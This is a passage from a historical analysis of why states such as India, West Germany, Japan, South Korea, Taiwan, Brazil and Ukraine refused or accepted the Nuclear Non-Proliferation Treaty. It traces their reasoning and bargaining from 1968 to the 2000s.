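Husain thought little of most of them. He called the complaint about vertical proliferation "purely tactical", because nearly every other government understood the treaty to be about stopping the spread of weapons to new countries. The superpowers had also told India privately that they had to keep their lead over China for as long as China threatened others, so India was publicly demanding a halt to an arms race that gave it some protection. On the question of inspections, Husain noted that Britain and the United States had offered to open their civilian plants, but a government with a weapons programme could still hide anything inside that programme. He advised mentioning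 the issue only lightly, because pressing it would only embarrass the Soviet Union, which had refused to make the same offer. He took the link with disarmament more seriously and wanted to support proposals that would strengthen it.

He advised in the note that India should not make too much of the Chinese threat, because other governments might take it for India's main reason for refusing the treaty and try to remove that reason with better security assurances. He added that more talk of the threat would frighten Indians and strengthen the demand for a bomb.

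A committee of senior officials discussed the note a week later, and Haksar turned the results into instructions for the delegation in New York. *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968) opens by recalling that India had declined to sign the Japanese Peace Treaty of 1951 because it was "unequal and discriminatory". Haksar argued that the NPT would add another division to a world already split by ideology, alliances and wealth. Refusing to sign would be a protest against arsenals that he put at 320,000 megatons, compared with about six used in the whole of the Second World War.

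Haksar advised the delegation to vote for any amendment that strengthened the link with disarmament, and then explain that it did not go far enough. He thought it safe to predict that none would. The delegation should not mention Pakistan, lead any move to delay the treaty or use a polemical tone. On the security resolution, the committee had wanted to vote against the paragraph that limited help to treaty members, but Haksar preferred to abstain. Husain had argued for caution because India might one day want to benefit from the superpowers' promise if China threatened it.

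### Discrimination or the weapons option?

Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, a study from a defence institute in New Delhi, draws on the two documents and the committee's paper between them. He argues that Indian leaders used idealistic language to disguise a decision made in the national interest, which included keeping open the option of nuclear weapons. He points out that they had decided to refuse before the final draft reached the General Assembly, and had planned to call every improvement inadequate. He also reads Husain's advice on China as a sign that India wanted to avoid a better guarantee, since accepting one would have made it harder to refuse the treaty.

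Much of this is convincing. A government that sincerely wanted a fairer treaty would have proposed amendments, and India decided not to because it might then have had to sign. The early decision is weaker evidence, since Washington and Moscow's January 1968 draft already contained the main terms and India could have rejected them on their merits.

The instructions do mention keeping options open and India's right to nuclear weapons, as Kumar also says, but in the passage as a whole Haksar gives the option less weight than Kumar does. Haksar wrote, "This is not simply a matter of our keeping the so-called options open." The word "simply" implies that the option mattered. He claimed for India the same right to nuclear weapons as any other sovereign state, but went on to call possessing them neither necessary nor desirable.

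The best evidence that India's objection to discrimination was sincere is how it treated other agreements. It refused the peace treaty with Japan, which did not affect its option to build nuclear weapons. In 1963 it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which formally treats all members alike, even though China was close to a bomb and India had none. That treaty restricted India less than the NPT would have, because it left underground tests legal. Still, accepting an equal restriction and later refusing an unequal one is what we should expect from a government that objected to inequality.

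Haksar's comparison with Japan is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Kumar, Haksar added his opening paragraphs to make the refusal consistent with India's earlier foreign policy. He may have believed what he wrote, but he was also writing talking points for a delegation. Husain, the more cynical of the two, had less reason to embellish.

It is also unclear whether India was working on a weapon. According to the US State Department, an Indian diplomat, Rikhi Jaipal, told the Canadians in strict confidence that April that he had just looked into the atomic programme. He said he had found nothing that could quickly be turned to weapons, and nobody in authority who was seriously interested in them. Jaipal may not have known everything, or may have wanted to reassure a supplier. A small group of scientists was still studying underground explosions. The National Interest's *Recent Declassification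 of India's Secret 'Long Telegram' Shows Why It Went Nuclear* relies on a note from Haksar's files, possibly from 1968, that discusses making nuclear arms with a range of 2,000 to 3,000 miles. But the Wilson Center's *Waiting for the Bomb* questions the note's origin and importance.

Some senior scientists saw good reasons not to build a small arsenal. Homi Sethna, who later ran the main nuclear research centre, said in 1966 that one or two bombs would be worse than none because they would invite a Chinese attack. He thought India would need about 150. Gallois was teaching nearly the opposite in France. Making twenty bombs a year would have raised annual operating costs to $100 million, not counting aircraft or missiles.

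India was therefore probably hedging. It had not decided to build a bomb, but it did not want to promise never to build one. Discrimination was a convenient grievance but also a real one, because the inequality that mattered most to India was with China. The treaty would have recognised a hostile neighbour's right to nuclear weapons while requiring India to give up its own right to them, so India's objection to being ranked below China was partly about security.

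This also explains why India could tolerate some inspection. In December 1966 Sarabhai had accepted IAEA safeguards on a power reactor that Canada was helping to build in Rajasthan. Newspapers demanded his dismissal, but the government kept the arrangement. Safeguards on one imported reactor left the rest of the programme free. The NPT would have covered all of it, and India would not accept that kind of control.

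### Would a firm guarantee have changed the answer?

By 1967 a guarantee probably would not have persuaded India to sign the treaty. On 3 May, the day after he reported on his mission, Jha advised that India should not promise never to make nuclear weapons, whether or not it got a guarantee. Gandhi had gone almost as far two weeks earlier, when she wrote to de Gaulle on the day her envoys saw Johnson. She told him that China's military power was too great a danger for India to give up developing nuclear weapons, and he replied that he completely understood.

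A year later she told the Canadian high commissioner that her policy was not to depend on anyone's promises, because people broke them too often. She also said she had sent Jha abroad only to find out what Shastri had discussed, since Shastri had left no records. This is hard to believe, because Jha had handed the State Department a written list of terms. She may have wanted to play down a mission that had failed.

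Non-alignment made it difficult for India to arrange a firm security guarantee, but Jha believed that both superpowers would resist a Chinese attack for reasons of their own. If he was right, India already had most of the protection that a guarantee could offer, and signing the NPT would have meant giving up the weapons option for very little extra safety.

India might have answered differently under Shastri, who was openly asking for help before there was a treaty to refuse, but nobody tested this. Sarkar (2014), in *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power*, argues that the Johnson administration wanted to prevent an Indian bomb but was unwilling to do what was necessary. South Asia had become a lower priority, and American officials believed that India would eventually go nuclear whatever the United States did.

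The informal protection did not last either. Jha's calculation depended on both superpowers remaining hostile to China, but in July 1971 Henry Kissinger was in Beijing preparing a visit by President Nixon. That August, India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union under which the two would consult if either was attacked, so non-alignment proved more flexible than B.K. Nehru had suggested. In 1962 an American carrier had been heading to the Bay of Bengal to help India, but in December 1971, during India's war with Pakistan, Nixon sent a carrier group there as a warning to India.

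### The explosion of May 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, a category that Husain had told Gandhi six years earlier was untenable.

The test was legal under the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and India had not joined the NPT. Canada considered the test a breach of trust and suspended nuclear cooperation within days. Few other governments accepted India's description of it as "peaceful".

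India's 1974 nuclear test suggests that it objected to more than discrimination, since it could have protested discrimination without exploding anything. Yet India stopped after one test and did not immediately build weapons, which a government set on having an arsenal probably would not have done. In a separate article, Sarkar argues that this restraint challenged a belief central to the nonproliferation system, that any country able to make nuclear weapons will certainly do so. American intelligence analysts could find no clear policy behind the test, according to a June 1974 note cited by Frontline.

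The explosion came more than seven years after the cut-off date, so it did not change India's status under the NPT. India could still join only by giving up whatever it had built. It was still outside the treaty when it tested weapons in 1998 and when nuclear exporters exempted it from their rules in 2008.

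## Why most states accepted non-nuclear status, 1965–1980

India's refusal was unusual. About sixty governments signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened. According to Asterisk, the treaty had 91 members by 1975 and has 191 today. In 2016 Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed only five countries outside the treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan and North Korea, which had joined and then announced its withdrawal.

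Since India's test in 1974, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six, which leaves nine nuclear states. The examples of China, France and India alone would suggest that any country able to build a bomb will insist on having one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, thought so in 1960, when he wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation. Kennedy's 1963 forecast was similarly gloomy, and after India's test the CIA listed ten more countries that might go nuclear.

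Membership figures overstate the treaty's success, because most members could not have built a bomb in 1968 and gave up nothing by promising not to. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts about thirty states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were among the states with a real choice. Each faced a dangerous neighbour and had, or was acquiring, the industry to build a bomb.

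### West Germany

In 1954, as it prepared to join NATO, West Germany promised not to produce nuclear weapons. According to History News Network's *Documents show that JFK was worried that Germany might build nukes*, Kennedy once said privately that he would consider "hauling out" American forces from Western Europe if the West Germans broke this promise. By 1966 American intelligence thought West Germany could produce enough material for a weapon within two years, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records.

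The promise still left room for a share in NATO's nuclear weapons, which the multilateral force had seemed to offer. After dropping the force, the United States supported a Nuclear Planning Group, in which West Germany could discuss nuclear strategy with its allies but had no say in a decision to fire. According to a 1967 American intelligence note, also published by the National Security Archive, West German officials had always hoped to get something in return for going without the bomb, and some had thought it would be the multilateral force. Under the NPT they would make the promise to Moscow as well and get nothing from Moscow in return.

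West German critics of the treaty often raised industrial objections. They feared that inspectors from communist countries would steal reactor designs, and that their companies would miss the discoveries that came out of weapons research. Hughes (1967), in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, told the secretary of state that these complaints were secondary. He thought West Germans were angrier at the prospect of ranking below Britain and France forever, and at the idea that Washington and Moscow had made a deal behind their backs. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, said the treaty would "institutionalize inequality". He explained that his country had put up with the existing inequalities because it hoped they were temporary.

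West Germans resented a permanent lower rank about as much as the French or the Indians did. Conservatives called the treaty a "superpower diktat" and "a Versailles of cosmic dimension". Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister, threatened to break up the governing coalition over it. According to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, an American diplomat found no supporters of the treaty among the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials. Yet Hughes predicted that West Germany would sign, and it did in November 1969.

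Scholars disagree about how far American threats explain why states accepted non-nuclear status. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a protector may have to threaten to abandon an ally as well as reassure it. His main evidence is a February 1968 meeting between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, an envoy of Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. Rostow said that West Germany would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed if it refused the treaty and built its own weapons. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds Gerzhoy's case convincing.

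Lanoszka doubts that the American threat to withdraw troops made West Germany accept the treaty. He points out that West German leaders had already decided against building their own bomb, and that Barzel left the threat out of his written summary for Kiesinger. Kiesinger never signed the treaty. The United States did use the threat of withdrawal, but mostly to get money. By 1963, keeping six divisions in West Germany cost it about $675 million a year in foreign exchange, and it wanted the West Germans to spend as much on American weapons. They agreed, then fell far behind on the payments. Since threatening to remove troops did not get these bills paid on time, another such threat is unlikely to have settled the question of the treaty.

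But West German leaders hardly needed Rostow to explain their position. Egon Bahr, an adviser to the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, asked in 1968 whether the country could risk acting "not just without, but against the allies", and thought the answer was obvious. Kiesinger said in 1969 that there was nothing one could do against a superpower, and that West Germany would have to sign in the end. Because the country depended on American protection, its leaders felt pressure to sign even without frequent threats.

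Domestic politics determined when West Germany signed the NPT. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and in July 1968 he wrote to Chancellor Kiesinger that the credibility of this policy depended on signing. Because signing served the policy, it was easier to accept an arrangement that almost nobody in West Germany liked. Brandt became chancellor after the September 1969 election and signed on 28 November. West Germany concluded a treaty with Moscow in 1970, entered the United Nations in 1973 and ratified the NPT in 1975.

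### What the West Germans got for signing

West Germany bargained hard before signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to *West Germany's Signature of the NPT* (2018), the Soviet Union would not ratify the treaty until West Germany had signed, and the United States wanted to ratify together with the Soviet Union. West Germany therefore had bargaining power because it could delay the whole treaty.

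The West Germans had the most success in resisting a permanent commitment. Washington and Moscow had proposed a treaty of unlimited duration but settled for 25 years, a concession that lost its value when the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995. The right to withdraw lasted longer, but the West Germans deserve little credit for it, because the drafters copied it almost word for word from the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

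They also reduced outside control. West Germany belonged to Euratom, the European Community's atomic agency, which already inspected its members' civilian plants. The superpowers agreed that Euratom's inspectors could carry out the IAEA's checks, so fewer inspectors from the Soviet bloc would visit West German companies. To calm fears about technology, President Johnson proposed in February 1967 that the treaty promise every member the full benefits of peaceful nuclear energy. Article IV of the final text included this promise, which other non-nuclear countries had also wanted.

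Giving West Germany a higher rank would have wrecked the treaty, but the United States left it some hope by declaring that a future federal Europe could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it. Alberque (2017) shows that American and Soviet negotiators also worded the treaty so that NATO could keep its existing nuclear arrangements, which kept American weapons ready for allied forces to use. When West Germany signed, the American secretary of state reaffirmed the guarantee to defend it, according to the U.S. State Department's *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures* (1969). West Germany gave up the option of building a bomb, which it had no plans to do, and kept most of the protection it got from its allies' nuclear weapons.

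### Japan

Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but took more than six years to ratify it. It first wanted assurance that inspectors would not treat it worse than Euratom's members. In 1973 the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japanese plants by the same methods and no more intensively, provided that Japan set up a proper system of its own for tracking nuclear material.

The best guide to Japanese reasoning is *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper. It admits that the NPT is "an unequal Treaty" but recommends joining soon. It argues that some countries already had nuclear weapons, and that letting everyone else have them would be a dangerous way to make countries equal. Indian officials knew this argument too, but Japan could accept it more easily because it had an American security guarantee and had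 recently established diplomatic relations with China.

The ministry worried more about fuel. Japan wanted nuclear power to replace oil, and it bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States. Since 1971 the American government had been able to stop deliveries that conflicted with its duties under the NPT. Japan would depend on American fuel whether or not it joined the treaty, but joining, even at a lower rank, would make the supply more secure.

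Some Japanese politicians wanted to stay out of the treaty to keep the "freedom of nuclear armament". The ministry thought this freedom was useless as a bargaining chip because Japan's policy against having nuclear weapons and its neighbours' likely reaction made a Japanese bomb unrealistic. In the paper, the officials who most wanted Japan to join also reassured their colleagues that it could use the withdrawal clause if it ever found that it could not protect itself without a bomb.

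American pressure mattered less in Japan than in West Germany. Lanoszka writes that the United States was reluctant to coerce Japan, and that Japan ratified the NPT in June 1976 largely on its own initiative. He also thinks Japan was hedging. China's bomb and the US retreat from Vietnam had made Japanese leaders doubt American protection, and from the late 1960s they took more interest in enrichment and reprocessing. Energy was probably the main reason for this interest, and the NPT allowed Japan to keep plants for both.

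### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan got much worse terms. Both needed American protection badly, and neither could hold up the treaty as West Germany had.

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) cites research by Se Young Jang, who thinks the main trigger was Nixon's 1970 decision to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. Park worried that the United States would abandon South Korea if wider American interests required it. By late 1974 American officials knew that he was negotiating to buy a French plant for separating plutonium.

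Canada made the NPT a condition of selling South Korea a reactor, so Park ratified the treaty in April 1975, but he did not give up the French plant. When the American ambassador demanded its cancellation that September, the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, refused and complained that Japan was doing the same thing. He had a point, because Japan had not yet ratified the treaty. The comparison was probably especially painful for a country that had been a Japanese colony until 1945. The Americans were more worried by the size of the plant. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, told the South Korean ambassador that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the type that destroyed Nagasaki.

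The United States then threatened South Korea's supply of reactors. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott told Henry Kissinger that officials wanted to warn Seoul it might lose a loan for its second American-built power reactor. Another memo, from the National Security Archive, puts the credits at $249 million and says future nuclear cooperation was also at risk. France did not object to losing the sale as long as somebody repaid the manufacturer's costs. Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme in December, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

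Lanoszka argues that economic pressure of this kind works better than threatening to abandon an ally, because fear of abandonment is often why the ally wants a bomb. Events in 1977 support his argument. President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, and American officials soon became alarmed again about its nuclear intentions. One South Korean scientist suggested that the United States could solve the problem by giving his country the same nuclear umbrella it gave Japan. The ambassador was baffled, since South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Carter later dropped the withdrawal.

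Taiwan ratified the NPT but submitted to far more control than the treaty required. In 1972 the CIA judged that Taiwan meant to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. Its research reactor, the same Canadian model that India had used, could produce enough plutonium for about two weapons a year. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how American officials confronted the government three years in a row. In September 1976 Taiwan promised to stop all work related to reprocessing. A few months later an inspector found an opening in the reactor's fuel pond that the IAEA was not monitoring, though nobody found that any material was missing.

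The Carter administration now demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor for a time, end its enrichment and reprocessing work, hand over its plutonium, and avoid any research that the United States considered useful for a bomb. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave in. When American experts suspected a secret enrichment project in 1978, Chiang, by then president, complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he again promised not to build a weapon. Within months the United States had broken off diplomatic relations and given notice that it would end the defence treaty.

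Taiwan had accepted extensive control in return for protection that proved temporary. Some of its scientists kept working on the programme. In 1988, after the deputy director of its nuclear institute disappeared with his family, American officials found a new facility for handling radioactive material and made Taiwan dismantle it and permanently close the reactor. The CIA had recruited agents inside the research establishment. Threats to cut off supplies and protection could stop a programme, but the United States had to keep monitoring because they did not convince everyone involved that it should stop.

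### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil abstained when the General Assembly voted on the NPT in 1968, and both then stayed out of the treaty. Argentine diplomats said that it disarmed the unarmed. As Brazil's foreign minister in 1963, João Augusto de Araújo Castro had given a UN speech on disarmament, development and decolonisation that Vargas, in *Um mundo que também é nosso*, calls the best known in Brazilian diplomatic history. He later argued that the great powers were trying to freeze the distribution of world power, partly through the NPT. In his view, the treaty treated strong countries as responsible adults and weak ones as children, although history gave little reason to think that power made governments responsible.

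Brazil also had a practical grievance. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) traces Brazil's view of the nuclear order to distrust of advanced countries that had tried to deny it technology. In 1975 Brazil arranged to buy reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany, and the United States tried to stop the deal. West Germany had ratified the NPT a few weeks earlier, and the treaty evidently did not prevent its industry from making such deals.

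Neither Argentina nor Brazil faced an enemy like the Soviet Union or China, so they are better evidence than India that a government may reject a lower rank even when it is fairly safe. Their safety also made refusal less risky, since they had no protector whose departure would have put them in serious danger. Military governments in both countries worked on enrichment in secret, partly because each wondered what the other was doing.

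This rivalry faded after civilians took power in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The new presidents toured each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The inspections applied equally to both countries, unlike those under the NPT. With less to fear from each other, the two governments had less reason to keep the option of building weapons, while staying outside the treaty made it harder to buy technology and win other countries' trust. Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

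By then the treaty had no end date, so Brazil accepted a more permanent version than the one it had refused. Refusing the rules had become less useful, but Brazil still thought they were unfair. Brazil's government (2015) told that year's NPT conference that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was only a means to getting rid of them all.

### What the accepting states had in common

The four governments that gave up a real option to build nuclear weapons in these years all relied on the United States for protection. Because they could lose that protection, the United States could use it to press them. Protection did not remove interest in the bomb, since by Gerzhoy's count 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. India had no such protector, and France had one but was able to defy it.

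Sweden and Switzerland were exceptions. Both were neutral and had looked into building a bomb, but they still signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Switzerland in the same week as West Germany. A formal security guarantee was therefore not essential, at least for countries that had no quarrel with a nuclear neighbour.

The NPT also allowed states to withdraw. In practice, leaving would have been hard for any of the four, since it would have frightened their neighbours and angered the protector they relied on. The legal right still mattered, because a Japanese official could recommend the treaty without claiming that Japan would never need a bomb. West Germans had wanted the same flexibility, and Germans are discussing nuclear weapons again today. Germany still has the legal right to leave the NPT, though Payne (2026) doubts that it will under present conditions.

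Finally, the treaty restricted nuclear weapons but left states' economies largely alone. Many politicians in Japan and West Germany resented ranking below Britain and France in nuclear weapons, but by 1980 their countries had larger economies than either, behind only the United States in the non-communist world.

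## What refusal and acceptance later brought, 1991–2026

China joined the NPT in March 1992 and France in August, both as nuclear-weapon states. They had stayed out for more than twenty years and gave up very little by joining. Both went on testing nuclear weapons until 1996. China, which had denounced the nuclear monopoly in 1963, now belonged to the group of five states whose nuclear weapons the treaty recognised.

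China and France could join on these terms only because they had tested before the treaty's cut-off date. India had not, and it suffered much more for its refusal. The Chinese and French experience may therefore offer little encouragement to a government considering refusing a subordinate position today.

### What refusal cost India

Indira Gandhi had warned in 1968 that refusing the treaty might mean "the stoppage of aid and stoppage of help", according to *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, the Indian government's May 1998 paper for parliament.

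After India's 1974 nuclear test, the U.S. Congress passed a law in 1978 that barred nuclear exports to non-nuclear states unless they opened all their nuclear plants to inspection. India refused, so it lost American fuel for its Tarapur reactors. It found other sellers until 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, adopted the same rule. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, judges that these cut-offs significantly slowed Indian nuclear power and damaged other high-technology industries. Weiss helped write the 1978 law and may overstate its effects, but Indian governments complained about them too.

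### The extension, the test ban and the tests

In May 1995 the NPT's members made the treaty permanent. In return, the nuclear powers promised a ban on all nuclear tests and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, but China tested a weapon four days later. India had no vote on the extension and did not send an observer.

Two days after the Chinese test, the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, told India's upper house that India would not sign the NPT in its present form and that its nuclear programme was "geared exclusively for peaceful purposes" (Rajya Sabha, *Need of Having a National Consensus for India's Nuclear Policy*, 1995). This was not candid, since Weiss reports that in 1981 India had made the plutonium core for at least one of the devices it later tested. Gopalrao Patil, a member of the house, was franker and urged India to build hydrogen bombs.

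The extension did not change India's legal position, but it made the five look even less likely to give up their weapons. The test ban was more urgent because it could have stopped India from proving new designs. India had itself proposed an end to testing in 1954. In August 1996 its delegate, Arundhati Ghose, opposed the final text because it did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm within any set period, and because it let them keep improving their weapons through computer simulation and other non-explosive methods (United Nations, *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told*, 1996).

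She also objected that the treaty could not take effect unless India joined, which would put India under pressure to accept it. A newsletter, IPSG (1997), quotes India's representative as saying that India would "never sign this unequal treaty, not now, not ever". India blocked the text in Geneva, but supporters took it to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India.

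In a 1998 paper, the Indian government said more bluntly that it had rejected the test ban mainly to protect the option of nuclear weapons, because joining would have held India's nuclear potential at "an unacceptably low level". In 1968 Azim Husain had kept this kind of reasoning in a top-secret note.

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had just come to power, had long wanted the bomb, but the previous Congress government had also prepared a test in 1995 and reportedly stopped under American pressure. Kumar argues in *India and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the treaty's extension and the test ban did much to cause the tests, and that India might not have tested if it had been offered better terms. The timing supports this argument, but Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to the prime minister, also cited China's rise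 and tension with Pakistan when he defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Better treaty terms would not have removed either of those reasons.

The government's paper called India a nuclear-weapon state and added that this was not "a status for others to grant". Other governments did not recognize India as one. Pakistan tested its own weapons two weeks after India did, and the UN Security Council called on both countries to join the NPT as non-nuclear states. The United States imposed sanctions on India but began loosening them almost immediately, and lifted the rest soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

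### What India got in 2008

In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*, issued on 18 July 2005, Bush promised to seek changes to American law and international rules so that India could buy civilian nuclear technology. The statement described India as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should have the same benefits as other such states. This wording let each government describe the deal differently. According to Arms Control Today's *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation*, an American official insisted that Washington was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state, while Singh assured parliament that nothing in the statement limited India's weapons programme.

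On 6 September 2008, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including China, agreed by consensus to change the group's rules for India (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) allowed them to sell India reactors, fuel and related technology for civilian plants under IAEA inspection, even though India's military plants stayed closed to inspectors. No other country outside the NPT got this exemption.

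In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection. The Congressional Research Service (2006) calculated that the plan would put 14 of a possible 22 power reactors under inspection, up from 6. India also promised to accept stricter inspection rules for those plants, control its nuclear exports, and not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It would continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and support talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material.

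Most of this required little change from India, which already had a policy of not testing and did not sell sensitive technology. Weiss points out that India could decide which future reactors to open to inspection and could save all its own uranium for weapons, since it could now import fuel for power stations. It could also still test, though it would risk losing the new trade. American supporters of the deal replied that it at least brought more plants under inspection.

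Manmohan Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation". India's status under the NPT did not change, and suppliers later barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the treaty. The Hindu reported that India's foreign minister, S.M. Krishna, responded by telling the suppliers to honour their 2008 exemption for India in full.

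India got the exemption forty years after refusing the treaty, probably because of China. American officials denied that China was the reason, but Condoleezza Rice, who pushed for the 2005 deal as secretary of state, had written in 2000 that Washington should pay more attention to India when dealing with China. Pakistan, which had also refused the NPT and tested in 1998, asked for similar cooperation but got no exemption. Refusing the treaty had kept India's weapons option open, but American interest in India as a partner later reduced the penalty for refusing.

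### The weapons in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, more than 4,500 of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine. Only Russia and the United States had more on their territory. By May 1992 the short-range weapons had gone to Russia, and about 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers remained in Ukraine.

Ukraine had nuclear weapons but could not launch them on its own, though it might have been able to stop a launch. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) discusses a book by Mariana Budjeryn, who found that only Moscow could order a launch. President Leonid Kravchuk asked for a button that could block one, but his specialists could not make it work, so he had to rely on the local missile commander to consult him before obeying Moscow. Ukrainian officials, however, told American diplomats that a launch needed Kravchuk's order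 as well as Moscow's.

It is less clear who guarded the warheads in storage. Budjeryn thinks a department of the Russian defence ministry did. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, heard from Ukrainian officials, and later from retired Russian officers, that only Ukrainians guarded them.

Ukraine could perhaps have taken full control of the weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought it could have broken the Russian codes within 12 to 18 months. Budjeryn agrees that control was technically possible, but in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022) she says the intercontinental missiles were a poor deterrent against Russia because their range of 10,000 kilometres or more made them impractical against nearby targets. This objection does not apply to the bombers,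 which had hundreds of cruise missiles.

Maintenance was a bigger problem, because Soviet warheads did not last long and most of the plants that built and serviced them were in Russia. CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, also by Pifer, reports that Ukrainian officials looked into keeping some of the weapons and concluded that the country, whose economy was shrinking fast, could not afford the plants it would need.

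### What Ukraine was promised

Ukraine's parliament declared in July 1990 that the country would be free of nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and politicians also saw that they could not leave the Soviet Union while Moscow controlled nuclear forces on Ukrainian land. But after independence, they wanted something in return for giving up the weapons. Parliament claimed ownership of them, and some members wanted Ukraine to be recognized as a temporary nuclear power.

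In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia, which would pay for their uranium with fuel for Ukrainian power stations. The United States would pay to destroy the missiles and bombers. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) adds that Ukraine got relief from its oil and gas debts. Budjeryn says the payment also mattered to Ukraine because it implied that the warheads were Ukraine's to give up. Ukraine wanted to deal with Russia as an equal heir to the Soviet Union and resented being treated as a former province.

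The leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, on 5 December 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States promised Ukraine the following:

- They would respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
- They would not threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows.
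- They would not use economic pressure to make it serve their interests.
- They would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression, or the threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
- They would not use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear state.
- They would consult with Ukraine if a question arose about these promises.

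None of them promised to defend Ukraine. The closest commitment was to seek action by the Security Council, where Russia had a veto, and it applied only to nuclear aggression. India had considered a similar offer inadequate in 1968. Budjeryn notes that the memorandum repeated existing commitments except for a new duty to consult.

The Americans had insisted on "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to fight, but the Russian and Ukrainian texts, which are equally valid, use the word for guarantees. Despite this wording, Ukraine's negotiators knew they had not got the stronger commitment they had asked for. American officials had told them that the United States would act if Russia broke its word but would not send troops.

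Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began fighting in eastern Ukraine. When the signatories of the Budapest Memorandum met in Paris that March to consult, the Russian foreign minister was in the city but did not attend. Russia launched a full invasion in February 2022. By December 2024 the United States had given Ukraine well over $100 billion in aid, far more than the memorandum required, but the aid had not restored Ukraine's borders.

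Pifer thinks Ukraine would have been worse off in the 1990s if it had kept the weapons. It would have lost Western aid and loans, and Russia might have attacked it while it had no Western support. He helped negotiate the deal, so he has a reason to defend it, but this part of his argument is strong. It is much harder to say whether Russia would have invaded in 2022 if Ukraine had survived those years with a working arsenal. Pifer accepts that if Ukrainian officials had foreseen the invasion, they would have demanded firmer guarantees, which Washington and London would have refused.

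Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their Soviet weapons too. By 1996 all the warheads from these two countries and Ukraine were in Russia, according to the Belfer Center. Russia has not invaded Belarus or Kazakhstan, though Belarus has become so dependent on Moscow that it now hosts Russian nuclear weapons.

### Libya and North Korea

Libya had much less to give up. Muammar Gaddafi's government had bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's network, but it was still years from being able to build a weapon. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, it agreed to end its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Sanctions ended, foreign oil companies returned, and by 2006 Libya had full diplomatic relations with the United States.

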